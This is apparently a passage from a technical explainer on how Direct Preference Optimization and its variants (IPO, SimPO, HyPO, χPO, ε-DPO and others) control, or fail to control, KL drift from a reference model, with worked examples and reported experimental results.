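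The developer must then choose among the remaining checkpoints by quality, which the usual training statistics predict poorly. Rafailov and colleagues found that, within each model size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate. In the sweep by Liu and colleagues, the policy ranked the most pairs correctly at β = 0.005, where one model had got worse and the other produced degenerate text. Someone therefore has to judge actual responses, and can reuse the ones generated for the KL estimate.

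## Why can a DPO model drift although its loss contains the reference?

Suppose people compare only responses A and B from the three-response example and never judge C. The reference still gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Here are two policies that differ from it.

| | A | B | C | Margin of B over A, in nats | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
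| Near policy | 0.346 | 0.554 | 0.100 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Far policy | 0.038 | 0.062 | 0.900 | 0.69 | 1.76 |

Under the reference, B is 0.8 times as likely as A. Under both policies it is 1.6 times as likely, so the margin Δ is log 2 for both. The DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(βΔ), which doesn't include C, so the two policies have the same loss at every β. If two-thirds of people prefer B to A, every policy with a ratio of 1.6 is optimal at β = 1, and the KLs of these policies range from about 0.05 nats to almost 2.30.

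The loss uses only the reference's probabilities for A and B, and their ratio sets the baseline for the margin. Reverse KL is an average over the responses the current policy produces. The far policy produces C 90% of the time, so its KL depends mostly on C, which isn't in the loss.

### Accurate rewards on the data, unlimited KL elsewhere

Song and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the reference gives some response zero probability and that training went well, meaning that the squared difference between the implicit reward and the true reward, averaged over responses drawn from the reference, is at most ε. Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so the second assumption favors DPO by supposing that it also gets this constant right. Even so, some policy that satisfies this assumption has an infinite KL and therefore a penalized objective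 of minus infinity.

The proof also uses three responses, the third of which the reference never produces. The optimal policy splits all its probability between the other two. Lowering the implicit reward of each of these two by √ε multiplies their probabilities by exp(−√ε/β). The average squared error is then exactly ε, which the premise allows, and the remaining probability must go to the third response. If the reward error √ε and β are both 0.1, the third response gets 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%, of the probability.

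A language model normally gives every possible response a nonzero probability, so the infinite KL is an idealization, but the KL can still be very large. If the reference would produce the third response once in a billion attempts, a policy that produces it 63% of the time has a KL of at least 12 nats from the reference. The average reward error would hardly change, because such a rare response has almost no weight in an average over the reference's responses.

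The condition that fails here is global coverage. It requires a constant C_glo such that, for every policy, prompt and response,

$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

Since a policy could give any one response every time, this means the reference must give every response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. In the three-response example, C_glo is 10. For the 24-token continuations of Ziegler and colleagues, it would have to be at least about 10¹¹³, the number of possible continuations. Song and colleagues also prove that global coverage is sufficient. Under it, DPO's shortfall from the best penalized objective grows at most in proportion to C_glo√ε, but with a constant of 10¹¹³ this bound is too loose to be useful.

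For RLHF, local coverage is enough, which bounds the same ratio only for policies within a certain KL of the reference. The 2R′/β bound implies that the RLHF optimum lies in such a region. The local constant is at most C_glo and may be far smaller.

This comparison favours RLHF partly because of an extra assumption. The counterexample would also apply to RLHF if the reward model gave the third response an infinite score. Song and colleagues rule this out by assuming bounded scores, which the 2R′/β bound also requires. They make no such assumption for DPO because its implicit reward is a log-ratio between two models, which has no natural bound.

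In the opening example, suppose a reward model has learned the correct difference of log 2 between A and B but was trained on no data about C. If all its scores lie between −1 and 1 and β = 1, the optimal policy gives C at most 36% probability, and its KL from the reference is at most 0.28 nats. The optimal policy would match the far policy only if the reward model scored C 4.76 points above A. At β = 0.1, however, the optimal policy could give C nearly all the probability even with scores between −1 and 1. Bounded rewards therefore keep the policy close to the reference only when β is large enough relative to the range of scores.

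Like the 2R′/β bound, the guarantee for RLHF assumes an exact optimum. It also requires the local coverage constant to be reasonably small, although this constant can grow exponentially with the KL. Song and colleagues don't claim that local coverage is the weakest condition under which RLHF works.

Another example in the same paper doesn't depend on a missing response. Suppose the reference gives some response a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the implicit reward is 10 points too high for this response but correct for every other. The average squared error is only 0.01. Yet if all the true rewards are equal and β = 0.1, the policy gives this response practically every time. Its reverse KL is 9.2 nats and its forward KL is about 91, so the policy is far from the reference by both measures. This weakness isn't specific to DPO, because a separate reward model with the same error would have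 the same optimal policy. With PPO, though, the developer would at least see the KL growing in the training log.

### Changes that leave every margin the same

Under the far policy, A and B are each one ninth as probable as under the near policy, and C is nine times as probable. The ratio of A to B is unchanged, so the margin stays the same.

Rafailov and colleagues, in their study of over-optimization in direct alignment methods, describe such changes with linear algebra. They put the log-ratio of policy to reference for every possible response into one vector. Each recorded pair becomes a second vector, with +1 for the preferred response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. The dot product of the two vectors is the margin. If a policy change shifts the log-ratios in a direction whose dot product with every pair vector is zero, the shift lies in the null space of the data and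 has no effect on the loss.

There are far more possible responses than recorded pairs, so the null space is enormous. The argument that some of these changes move probability to unseen responses has two conditions:

- Some change lowers the probability of recorded responses without altering any margin.
- Every prompt has at least one possible response that isn't in the data, so there is somewhere for the lost probability to go.

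If a best policy exists and both conditions hold, infinitely many best policies assign probability to unseen responses. Rafailov and colleagues consider the first condition harder to satisfy, and they satisfy it with conflicting preferences, where one person prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. But lowering the log-probabilities of all the recorded responses to a prompt by the same amount always satisfies it. Conflicting preferences are instead useful because they give the DPO loss a minimum, which it lacks when judgments are unanimous.

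They then tested how a small network behaves when it has this freedom. In their toy problem, the network makes three choices in a row with three options each, so there are 27 possible sequences. They trained it to imitate three sequences and then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC with a single comparison between two of them. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the comparison, often concentrating it on a few, and this happened at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Results varied between DPO runs with the same β, and in some runs the preferred sequence kept much of its probability. The researchers deliberately used extremely little data, so the experiment shows that training can produce these results but not how often it would in a language model.

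### When one response always wins

DPO can also drift too far on responses that are in the data. As the previous section explained, when all judgments of a pair agree, no finite margin minimizes the loss. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability, whatever β is.

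This can happen even when people disagree about which response is better. If 80% of people prefer one response, three independent judgments will all favour it about half the time.

Azar and colleagues trained a policy to choose among three responses, using one comparison of each pair. The first response beat both others, and the second beat the third. After DPO training, the policy always gave the first response, at every β they tried. They argue that real datasets more often contain responses that never win. If a response appears only once and loses, DPO will push its probability towards zero, even though one comparison is weak evidence against it.

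A reward model has the same infinite target, but Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less vulnerable because reward models underfit in practice. Regularization keeps their scores finite, so the KL penalty can balance them. DPO has no separate reward-fitting stage in which this could happen, though Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can limit the problem there too.

Their alternative, IPO, starts from a more general objective, where y comes from the policy and y′ from the distribution that supplied the comparisons:

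$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y'|x)\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

If the Bradley–Terry model holds, choosing Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds of winning, gives the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. Log-odds have no upper limit. Going from a 99% chance of winning to 99.9% adds 2.31 to them, slightly more than going from 50% to 90%. IPO uses Ψ(q) = q instead, so the same two improvements add 0.009 and 0.4. No response can gain more than 1, so the KL penalty still matters when preferences are unanimous.

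The version that trains on recorded pairs uses the squared loss from the previous section, but its target margin is 1/(2β) instead of 1/β because β is on a different scale. When the reference gives two responses equal probability and one is always preferred, the optimal policies compare as follows.

| β | Preferred response, IPO | KL with IPO | KL with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 0.0003 | 0.69 |
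| 1 | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.65 | 0.69 |

So β controls the distance here, unlike in DPO, but the comparison here includes every possible response. The IPO loss also depends on the policy only through the margin, so the near and far policies from the opening example have equal IPO losses too.

Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a single optimum if the comparisons cover exactly the responses that the reference can produce. Their appendix gives an example with three responses, only two of which are compared, where infinitely many policies are optimal. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) likewise assumes that the sampling distribution and the reference both give every response a positive probability. Song and colleagues extend their infinite-KL result to IPO. These results are compatible with the lower KLs that IPO reached in the sweep over β, since limiting the margins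 can reduce drift in practice without ruling it out for unseen responses.

Benchmarks on subjects outside the preference data offer an indirect check on drift. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that models trained on HH-RLHF with DPO or IPO scored significantly lower afterward on HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion, and on two mathematics benchmarks. The rival method proposed in the paper maintained its scores. DPO doesn't always cause such losses, though. When Song and colleagues used it to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, the model's score on GSM8K, one of the same mathematics benchmarks, fell only from 74.9% to 73.6%, and its HellaSwag score rose slightly. They trained only the last four layers, which may have protected the model's other abilities.

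### Why preferred responses can become less likely

Under the far policy, the probability of B falls from 40% to 6%, even though people preferred it. The loss still falls because the probability of A drops by a larger factor. *DPO-Shift* (2025) shows this pattern in real training, where the likelihood of both preferred and rejected responses drops sharply after DPO, including on test data. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where preferred responses become less likely on average while the loss falls.

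Some of this is to be expected. Developers often fine-tune the reference on the preferred responses before running DPO. If the reference then produces roughly the same distribution of responses, Rafailov and colleagues note that

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}\right] \approx -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

The right-hand side is the negative of the forward KL, so it is never positive. Any movement away from the reference therefore lowers the average log-probability of preferred responses. In the paper's summarization experiments, the win rate rose at first as this average dropped, then fell as it dropped further.

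Song and colleagues find the assumption unrealistic, because the reference more plausibly resembles the source of both responses in a pair. In that case, only the average likelihood over preferred and rejected responses must fall, so the preferred ones could gain probability if the rejected ones lost more. The forward-KL argument makes falling likelihoods less alarming, but it doesn't show that they have to occur.

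Quality depends on where the probability goes. To find out, Razin and colleagues trained on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agrees with a statement. The table gives the largest drop in probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
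| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another spelling of "No", but also "Yes" |

The change in the first row is harmless, since the model still agrees. In the last row, training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes". Replacing DPO with IPO gave similar results.

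The drops in likelihood that Razin and colleagues found come from how a network represents its tokens. Conflicting labels can't explain them, since each run had one pair and one winner. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a rule under which a DPO step raises a response's likelihood if its true chance of winning exceeds the chance that the current model implies. Under this rule, a response that always wins should keep becoming more likely.

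### Unseen responses share weights with seen ones

The counterexamples so far show which policies have a low loss, but training may never reach the bad ones. Suppose each of A, B and C has its own adjustable logit, and plain gradient descent starts from the reference. Each step raises B's logit, lowers A's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. When the margin reaches log 2, the policy is (0.347, 0.555, 0.098), almost exactly the near policy. Starting at the reference kept the policy close, although the loss didn't require it to stay there.

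In some training setups, DPO raises the probability of responses that are absent from its data. Song and colleagues simulated DPO on 500 responses that shared no parameters, with half of them left out of the data, and the average probability of the omitted half rose.

A language model doesn't have a separate parameter for each response, so a change made for one response affects others. If a policy could adjust only how much it favours length, and A, B and C had lengths of 1, 2 and 3, doubling the odds of B over A would also double the odds of C over B. The policy would have to be (0.294, 0.471, 0.235), which is 0.12 nats from the reference, and the far policy would no longer be possible. The comparison between A and B would determine the probability of C, which would more than double. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether people would like C.

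Song and colleagues argue that this kind of generalization is important to the success of both RLHF and DPO. When responses share features, the data need to cover only the features, which is a much weaker requirement than covering every response. They simulated 100 responses described by 16 features and generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50, which did not include the best response. Both DPO and an online method lowered the probability of preferred responses in the data and raised that of the best response, so the falling likelihoods were a good sign here. However, the true rewards were an exact linear function of the features, which makes correct generalization much easier than in a language model.

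Razin and colleagues explain how shared weights can also move probability the wrong way. A model computes a token's logit by multiplying a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, by a vector W for that token. DPO increases the gap between the preferred and rejected logits, so it moves the hidden vector in the direction of W_w − W_l. Any other token's logit changes according to how well its vector lines up with this difference.

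A made-up example with two-dimensional vectors shows why this can go wrong. The first coordinate stands for negative meaning and the second for plain, everyday wording.

| Token | Vector | Starting probability | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (1, 1) | 0.85 | +0.30 |
| Never (rejected) | (1.5, 0.2) | 0.05 | −0.59 |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | 0.10 | +1.30 |

The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−0.5, 0.8). Much of the negative meaning they share cancels, and the remainder points towards "Yes". The average logit, weighted by the starting probabilities, rises by 0.36, which is more than the logit for "No" rises. "No" therefore becomes less likely from the first small step, even though its lead over "Never" grows.

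For longer responses, the similarity of the hidden vectors matters as well. Write H_w and H_l for the sums of the hidden vectors along the preferred and rejected responses. Razin and colleagues define a score for each pair, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

"Unintentional Unalignment" scores each preference pair by how similar the model's hidden embeddings of the two responses are (the CHES score). When models were trained with DPO on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, the preferred responses lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the losses.

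In safety training, DPO on pairs of similar answers can make a model refuse far fewer unsafe prompts. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe prompt. A judge model labelled the answers, and refusals counted as better than compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and another model chose the better one. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on test prompts were similar. This happened even though each starting model had written its own answers just before training.

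Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding a supervised term, which directly rewards the probability of preferred responses, also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

These datasets contained unusually many near-identical pairs, and Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is usually benign in that setting. Still, the experiment shows that the counterexamples remain relevant when responses share weights. Sharing greatly limits how freely the policy can change on unseen responses, but the network's representations then determine where the probability goes, and no one has checked those representations against human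 preferences.

### What remains without a reference model

Some methods drop the reference from the loss altogether. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, compares average log-probabilities per token and requires the preferred response to lead by a target γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w|x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l|x) - \gamma\right)$$

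Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response. This β only scales the difference in log-probability and has no link to a KL penalty. The target γ doesn't cap the scaled difference either, because the loss keeps falling as that difference grows past γ.

SimPO drops the reference from the loss, but this removes less restraint than it may seem to. In DPO, the reference contributes a fixed number for each pair, which is its log-probability gap between the two responses. Subtracting that number affects how much weight each pair gets and when its updates fade, but it doesn't restrain responses outside the preference data. If A, B and C are single tokens, the near and far policies have the same SimPO loss, just as they have the same DPO loss. Razin and colleagues also extend their analysis of displacement to SimPO.

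ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization), from Hong, Lee and Thorne in the same year, combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. Its loss adds a preference term, based on the odds of each response, to the supervised loss on the preferred response. The supervised loss is much lower for the near policy (−log 0.554 = 0.59) than for the far one (−log 0.062 = 2.79), and the preference term is also lower for the near policy.

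ORPO's supervised term ties the policy to the preferred responses in the data, not to the starting model. A policy that always answered B would have a supervised loss of zero but a KL of 0.92 nats from the starting model. If the preferred responses are good and varied, matching them may be better than staying near the starting model, but if there is only one per prompt, the loss keeps falling as the policy concentrates on it.

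With both PPO and DPO, the strongest remaining tie to the original model is that training starts from its weights. A low learning rate and a short run keep the policy from moving far, and the developer can save the starting model and measure the KL against it afterwards.

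## Can explicit KL control be added to DPO?

Measuring the KL after a DPO run shows how far the policy moved but can't limit that movement during the run. Changing the shape of the loss doesn't give direct control either. IPO gives each pair a finite target margin and Kruzhilov's rewritten loss separates the two effects of β, but both losses still depend only on the margins of stored pairs. The most direct fix is to sample responses from the policy during training, as PPO does.

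### A KL term on the model's own responses

Song and colleagues followed their counterexamples with a method called Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). They begin with a constrained problem, which is to fit the preferences as well as possible while keeping the KL below 2R′/β, the limit that bounded scores guarantee for RLHF. Without a reward model there is no known value for R′, so they replace the constraint with a penalty and choose its coefficient λ by hand:

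$$\min_\pi\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Each update uses two batches. The first contains stored preference pairs, from which the code computes the DPO loss. The second contains responses that the current policy generates to prompts from the same dataset, and the code computes each response's log-ratio of policy to reference. These responses need no labels, because estimating the KL takes only two log-probabilities for each.

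HyPO multiplies each response's log-probability by its log-ratio and treats the log-ratio as a constant when computing the gradient. This gives the same gradient as using k2 as the loss term. Using the plain log-ratio, k1, would not keep the policy close to the reference model.

The near and far policies from the previous section have equal DPO losses, but for any positive λ, the near policy has the lower total loss. If λ is very small, the best policy gives C a probability of 10.5%, almost the same as under the reference.

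Song and colleagues tested HyPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, with two sizes of the open Pythia model. GPT-4 judged the summaries, which could be up to 53 tokens long. The figures are averages over three seeds.

| Model | Method | KL in nats | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
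| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

The drop in KL is many times the variation between seeds. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where the standard deviation between seeds was about 2.5 percentage points for both methods. The DPO and HyPO runs ended at different KLs, so the table doesn't show whether DPO with a larger β would have matched HyPO's win rate at 27 nats. Even 27 nats is a lot for a short summary, at least half a nat per token.

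When the larger model was trained for five epochs instead of one, HyPO again stayed closer to the reference than DPO. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, the model scored 8.10 before training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO. HyPO's win rates on TL;DR were still below those earlier work reported for PPO.

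A reverse KL penalty can't fix every problem with DPO. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and one is always preferred. Moving all the probability to the preferred response gives a reverse KL of only 0.69 nats. With β and the penalty weight λ both at 0.1, the combined loss keeps falling as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, as the DPO loss does alone.

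A developer using HyPO can't choose the KL in advance, because λ is a coefficient, like β in PPO. But HyPO's training loop already produces the samples a controller needs, so a developer could adjust λ during training to move the KL towards a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did with β. That would give DPO roughly the same kind of KL control as PPO, with the same delays and sampling noise.

### New preferences from the current policy

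HyPO generates responses but doesn't collect feedback on whether they are good. In each round of iterative DPO, the current policy writes new responses, people or a model compare them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. A version that collects labels continuously is usually called online DPO. If the policy has drifted towards an unseen response such as C, C soon appears in the comparisons, and if people dislike it, training can push its probability back down.

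Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, propose an iterative version of DPO to remedy poor coverage, with labels from an outside reward model or from people. Their model, trained from the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr-SFT, reached a 34.8% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, ahead of many larger models.

The choice of reference matters more over repeated rounds than in a single run. Xiong and colleagues always use the initial policy as the reference, whereas a concurrent method they discuss uses the policy from the previous round. Ideal training with a fixed reference ends at the same KL regardless of the number of rounds, but with a moving reference the drift accumulates, as it does over successive PPO stages. In the three-response example, four rounds with a moving reference at β = 1 are equivalent to a single run at β = 0.25, and with enough rounds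 the policy always answers C. Xiong and colleagues say more generally that the moving-reference design optimizes the reward without regularization.

Even with a fixed reference, iterative DPO doesn't set the KL. It corrects the policy's preferences on the kinds of responses the policy currently produces, which may be more useful than keeping it close to the reference, but every round needs new labels. Between rounds, a developer can measure the KL from the same responses and change β for the next round.

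### Accepting updates only within a budget

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparison-based preference optimization (ComPO), which does start from a named KL value. ComPO makes many small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether each one makes the preferred responses in a batch more likely and the rejected ones less likely. It then combines the results into a single direction and moves the weights that way, rather than following the gradient of a preference loss.

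In the basic online scheme, the developer chooses a radius τ. The code computes the reverse KL the policy would have after each proposed update, accepts the update if this KL is at most τ, and otherwise leaves the policy unchanged. If the starting policy is within the radius, every later policy is too. Chen and colleagues also prove that, within this region, the policy's shortfall from the best penalized objective is at most C_τ times the square root of its average squared error on reward differences. The KL limit doesn't keep C_τ, the local coverage constant, small.

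The guarantee requires the exact KL of each candidate, which nobody can compute for a language model of realistic size. Estimating it instead would mean generating fresh responses from every candidate. Chen and colleagues take a cheaper route in practice. They sample from the current policy before the update, divide each response's log-ratio by its length, average the results to get d, and reduce the step size γ when d exceeds a threshold τ_p:

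$$\gamma_t = \frac{\gamma}{1 + \rho\,\max\{d - \tau_p,\, 0\}}$$

With ρ = 10 and d 0.1 above the threshold, for example, the step is half its normal size. The rule slows the drift but never stops or reverses it. The length-adjusted average isn't a KL divergence either, and can be negative even with unlimited samples. Chen and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't cover this version.

They applied it to three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters that had already gone through DPO. Compared with ComPO without the slowdown, it raised length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-4B-Base, 0.35 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 2.1 for Gemma-3-4B-it. In repeated runs of offline ComPO on another model, the same score had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so only the gain for Gemma is clearly larger than the variation between runs. These benchmark scores don't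 measure how far the slowdown reduced the KL.

### Letting β change during training

Some fixes avoid sampling and adjust β from statistics on the stored pairs. β-DPO (2024) does this for each batch. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) explain that β-DPO raises β when the pairs have large implicit reward margins, on the theory that a large margin means the two responses differ widely in quality and the model has little left to learn from them. They object that a rule meant for individual pairs shouldn't depend on which other pairs are in the batch.

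Their own method, ε-DPO, chooses β separately for every pair. It asks whether training with a slightly different β would have separated the two responses better. Training extra models to find out would be far too expensive, but the closed-form optimum offers a shortcut. Raising its factor exp(r/β) to the power λ gives exp(λr/β), which is the factor for a coefficient of β/λ. The optimal policy for β/λ is therefore a mixture of the two models already in memory:

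$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{1-\lambda}\;\pi_{\beta}(y|x)^{\lambda}$$

For text, the code approximates this one token at a time by adding λ times the policy's logits to (1 − λ) times the reference's. ε-DPO sets λ to 1 + ε and 1 − ε, equivalent to a slightly smaller and a slightly larger β. It then computes the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses under both mixtures and under the current policy.

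- If the gap shrinks steadily as β increases, the pair gets the smaller value, β/(1 + ε).
- If the gap grows steadily as β increases, the pair gets the larger value, β/(1 − ε).
- In any other case, β stays the same.

For the near policy, with B preferred to A and ε = 0.1, the gap is 0.54 with the smaller β, 0.47 for the current policy and 0.40 with the larger β, so the pair gets the smaller β. If A were preferred instead, the pair would get the larger β. For single-token responses like these, the test reduces to whether the margin is positive, meaning the implicit reward already ranks the pair correctly. Longer responses add a correction for the KL at successive tokens, but the tendency is similar. Lee and colleagues found that the pairs whose β would rise had smaller implicit reward margins on average, whereas β-DPO raises β for pairs with larger margins. Since a larger β scales up the gradient,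 Lee and colleagues' method makes the model train harder on pairs it has trouble ranking.

After each update, the average β in the batch becomes the new starting value, so β tends to fall once the model ranks most pairs correctly. If 70% of pairs lower β and 30% raise it, with ε = 0.01, β loses about a third of its value in 100 updates. The rule doesn't use a KL estimate, so nothing stops this decline when the policy has moved too far. Lee and colleagues describe the method as relaxing the KL penalty, and in their runs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a larger ε made both the win rate and the forward KL rise faster.

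They do present evidence that the extra drift improves the responses. They trained Gemma 2 2B on HH-RLHF with four values of β between 0.01 and 0.5, and used PairRM, a small ranking model, to judge the responses. ε-DPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's. They also tested TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training, either by copying the current policy at fixed intervals or by gradually merging its weights into the reference. TR-DPO drifted further than the other two methods and had a lower win rate than ε-DPO at the same KL. With four settings per method and one automatic judge, these results show the trade-off only roughly.

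On AlpacaEval 2, the Llama model's length-corrected win rate was 40.3% with DPO, 43.4% with β-DPO, about 43% with either form of TR-DPO and 46.4% with ε-DPO. The figures for the rival methods come from earlier papers, so differences in training setup may account for part of the gap. ε-DPO needs no extra passes through either model, so it takes the least compute to try of the methods here, but a developer still has to measure the KL to know what it is.

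### A stricter measure of distance

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, conclude that KL is too weak a penalty and turn to the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - 1\right)^2$$

The chi-squared divergence grows with the probability ratio between the policy and the reference model, while KL grows with the logarithm of that ratio. A KL budget of 2 nats allows the policy to give an answer 10% of the time when the reference model gives it one time in 5 billion. That answer alone contributes about 25 million to the chi-squared divergence.

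This choice has a good statistical justification. A policy's coverage coefficient is the average of π/π_ref over its own responses, which equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence. A reward model's average error on the policy's responses is at most the square root of this coefficient times its root-mean-square error on the reference's responses. In the previous section's example, where the reward was 10 points too high for a 1-in-10,000 response, the root-mean-square error was 0.1. A policy that always gives this response has a coefficient of 10,000, whose square root is 100, so the bound is 10 points, which equals the true error.

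To put the new penalty into DPO, Huang and colleagues derive the loss again from an objective that penalizes the chi-squared divergence and the KL together. They keep the KL because a chi-squared penalty alone can give some responses zero probability, which breaks the derivation. The method, called χPO, replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with a new function φ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\mathrm{clip}\left[\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}\right) - \beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]\right), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z$$

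The clip keeps the difference between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible true reward, with rewards starting at zero.

The mixed penalty limits increases in the probability of rare responses much more than KL alone does. Suppose all responses are equally good, but the learned reward is 1 point too high for a response with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives this response 69% of the time under the KL penalty and 0.09% of the time under the mixed penalty. In general, the mixed penalty lets a response's probability grow by a factor of at most roughly 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under KL alone. The drawback is that the mixed penalty also holds back rare responses that really are better. If the response in this example really were 1 point better, β would have to be about 0.0002 for the policy to give it half the time.

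Huang and colleagues prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy the reference covers well. The shortfall scales as √(C/n), where C is that policy's coverage coefficient and n is the number of preference pairs. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. Huang and colleagues also prove that adding a supervised term to DPO, one of the previous section's remedies for falling likelihoods, doesn't give the same protection in general.

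The assumptions are demanding, though. The pairs must come from the reference, training must find the exact optimum, and differences in implicit reward must stay within a fixed bound for every possible pair of responses. The bound on the shortfall contains a factor of exp(2R), about 22,000 for R = 5, so the bound is useful for comparing methods but not for predicting results. The best β depends on the coverage of the unknown best policy, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from data.

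Even the χPO loss can fail to penalize a large shift toward a response that never appears in the data. When people compare only A and B, two-thirds prefer B and β is 0.5, the near policy minimizes the loss, but so does a policy that gives C 98% of the time and is 2.16 nats from the reference. The added term z also has little effect when both recorded responses have become less likely than under the reference, which happens often in DPO training, as the previous section described. Both ratios are then below 1, so their difference adds less than β to the expression inside the clip. The assumption about implicit rewards would limit such policies, but the clip applies only to the recorded pairs.

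χPO therefore gives stronger protection than DPO at the same cost per update, under conditions that real datasets only partly meet. It doesn't give a developer a KL to set. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, also swap one divergence for another, but theirs measures the distance to the optimal policy, so it doesn't change the penalty for leaving the reference.

### Adjusting the strength after training

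The mixture formula behind ε-DPO comes from decoding-time realignment, which Tianlin Liu and others published in 2024 and applied after training instead of during it. A developer trains one policy, then mixes its logits with those of the reference model at each token. At λ = 0 the output comes from the reference, and at λ = 1 it comes from the trained policy. Values in between approximate policies trained with a larger β, and values above 1 approximate policies trained with a smaller β.

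In the three-response example, suppose the trained policy is the optimum for β = 0.25, at 1.95 nats. Setting λ to 0.5 gives the optimum for β = 0.5, at 0.92 nats. For a budget of 0.5 nats, λ should be about 0.35. The KL rises steadily with λ when the formula applies to whole responses. For token-by-token mixing, a developer can sample at a few values of λ, measure the KL at each, and search for the λ that meets the budget. Of the fixes here, this one comes closest to letting a developer choose the KL directly, and it needs no second training run.

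Mixing a policy with the reference reduces how far it has moved but doesn't change the direction. An equal mixture of the far policy and the reference lowers the KL from 1.76 to 0.53 nats, but it still gives C 50% of the time and halves the margin of B over A. The near policy has the full margin at a tenth of that KL. So if DPO has moved probability to bad responses, a smaller λ reduces both the harm and the benefit.

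Mixing logits also requires running two models for every generated token, which roughly doubles the computation. Averaging the two models' weights avoids this because it produces a single network of the original size. The developer again chooses a fraction between 0 and 1 and measures the KL. But a network's outputs don't change in proportion to its weights, so no formula connects the fraction to a value of β, and an average of two good models may not be good. It is therefore more important to check samples at several fractions than it is with mixed logits.

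### A safety constraint is not a KL budget

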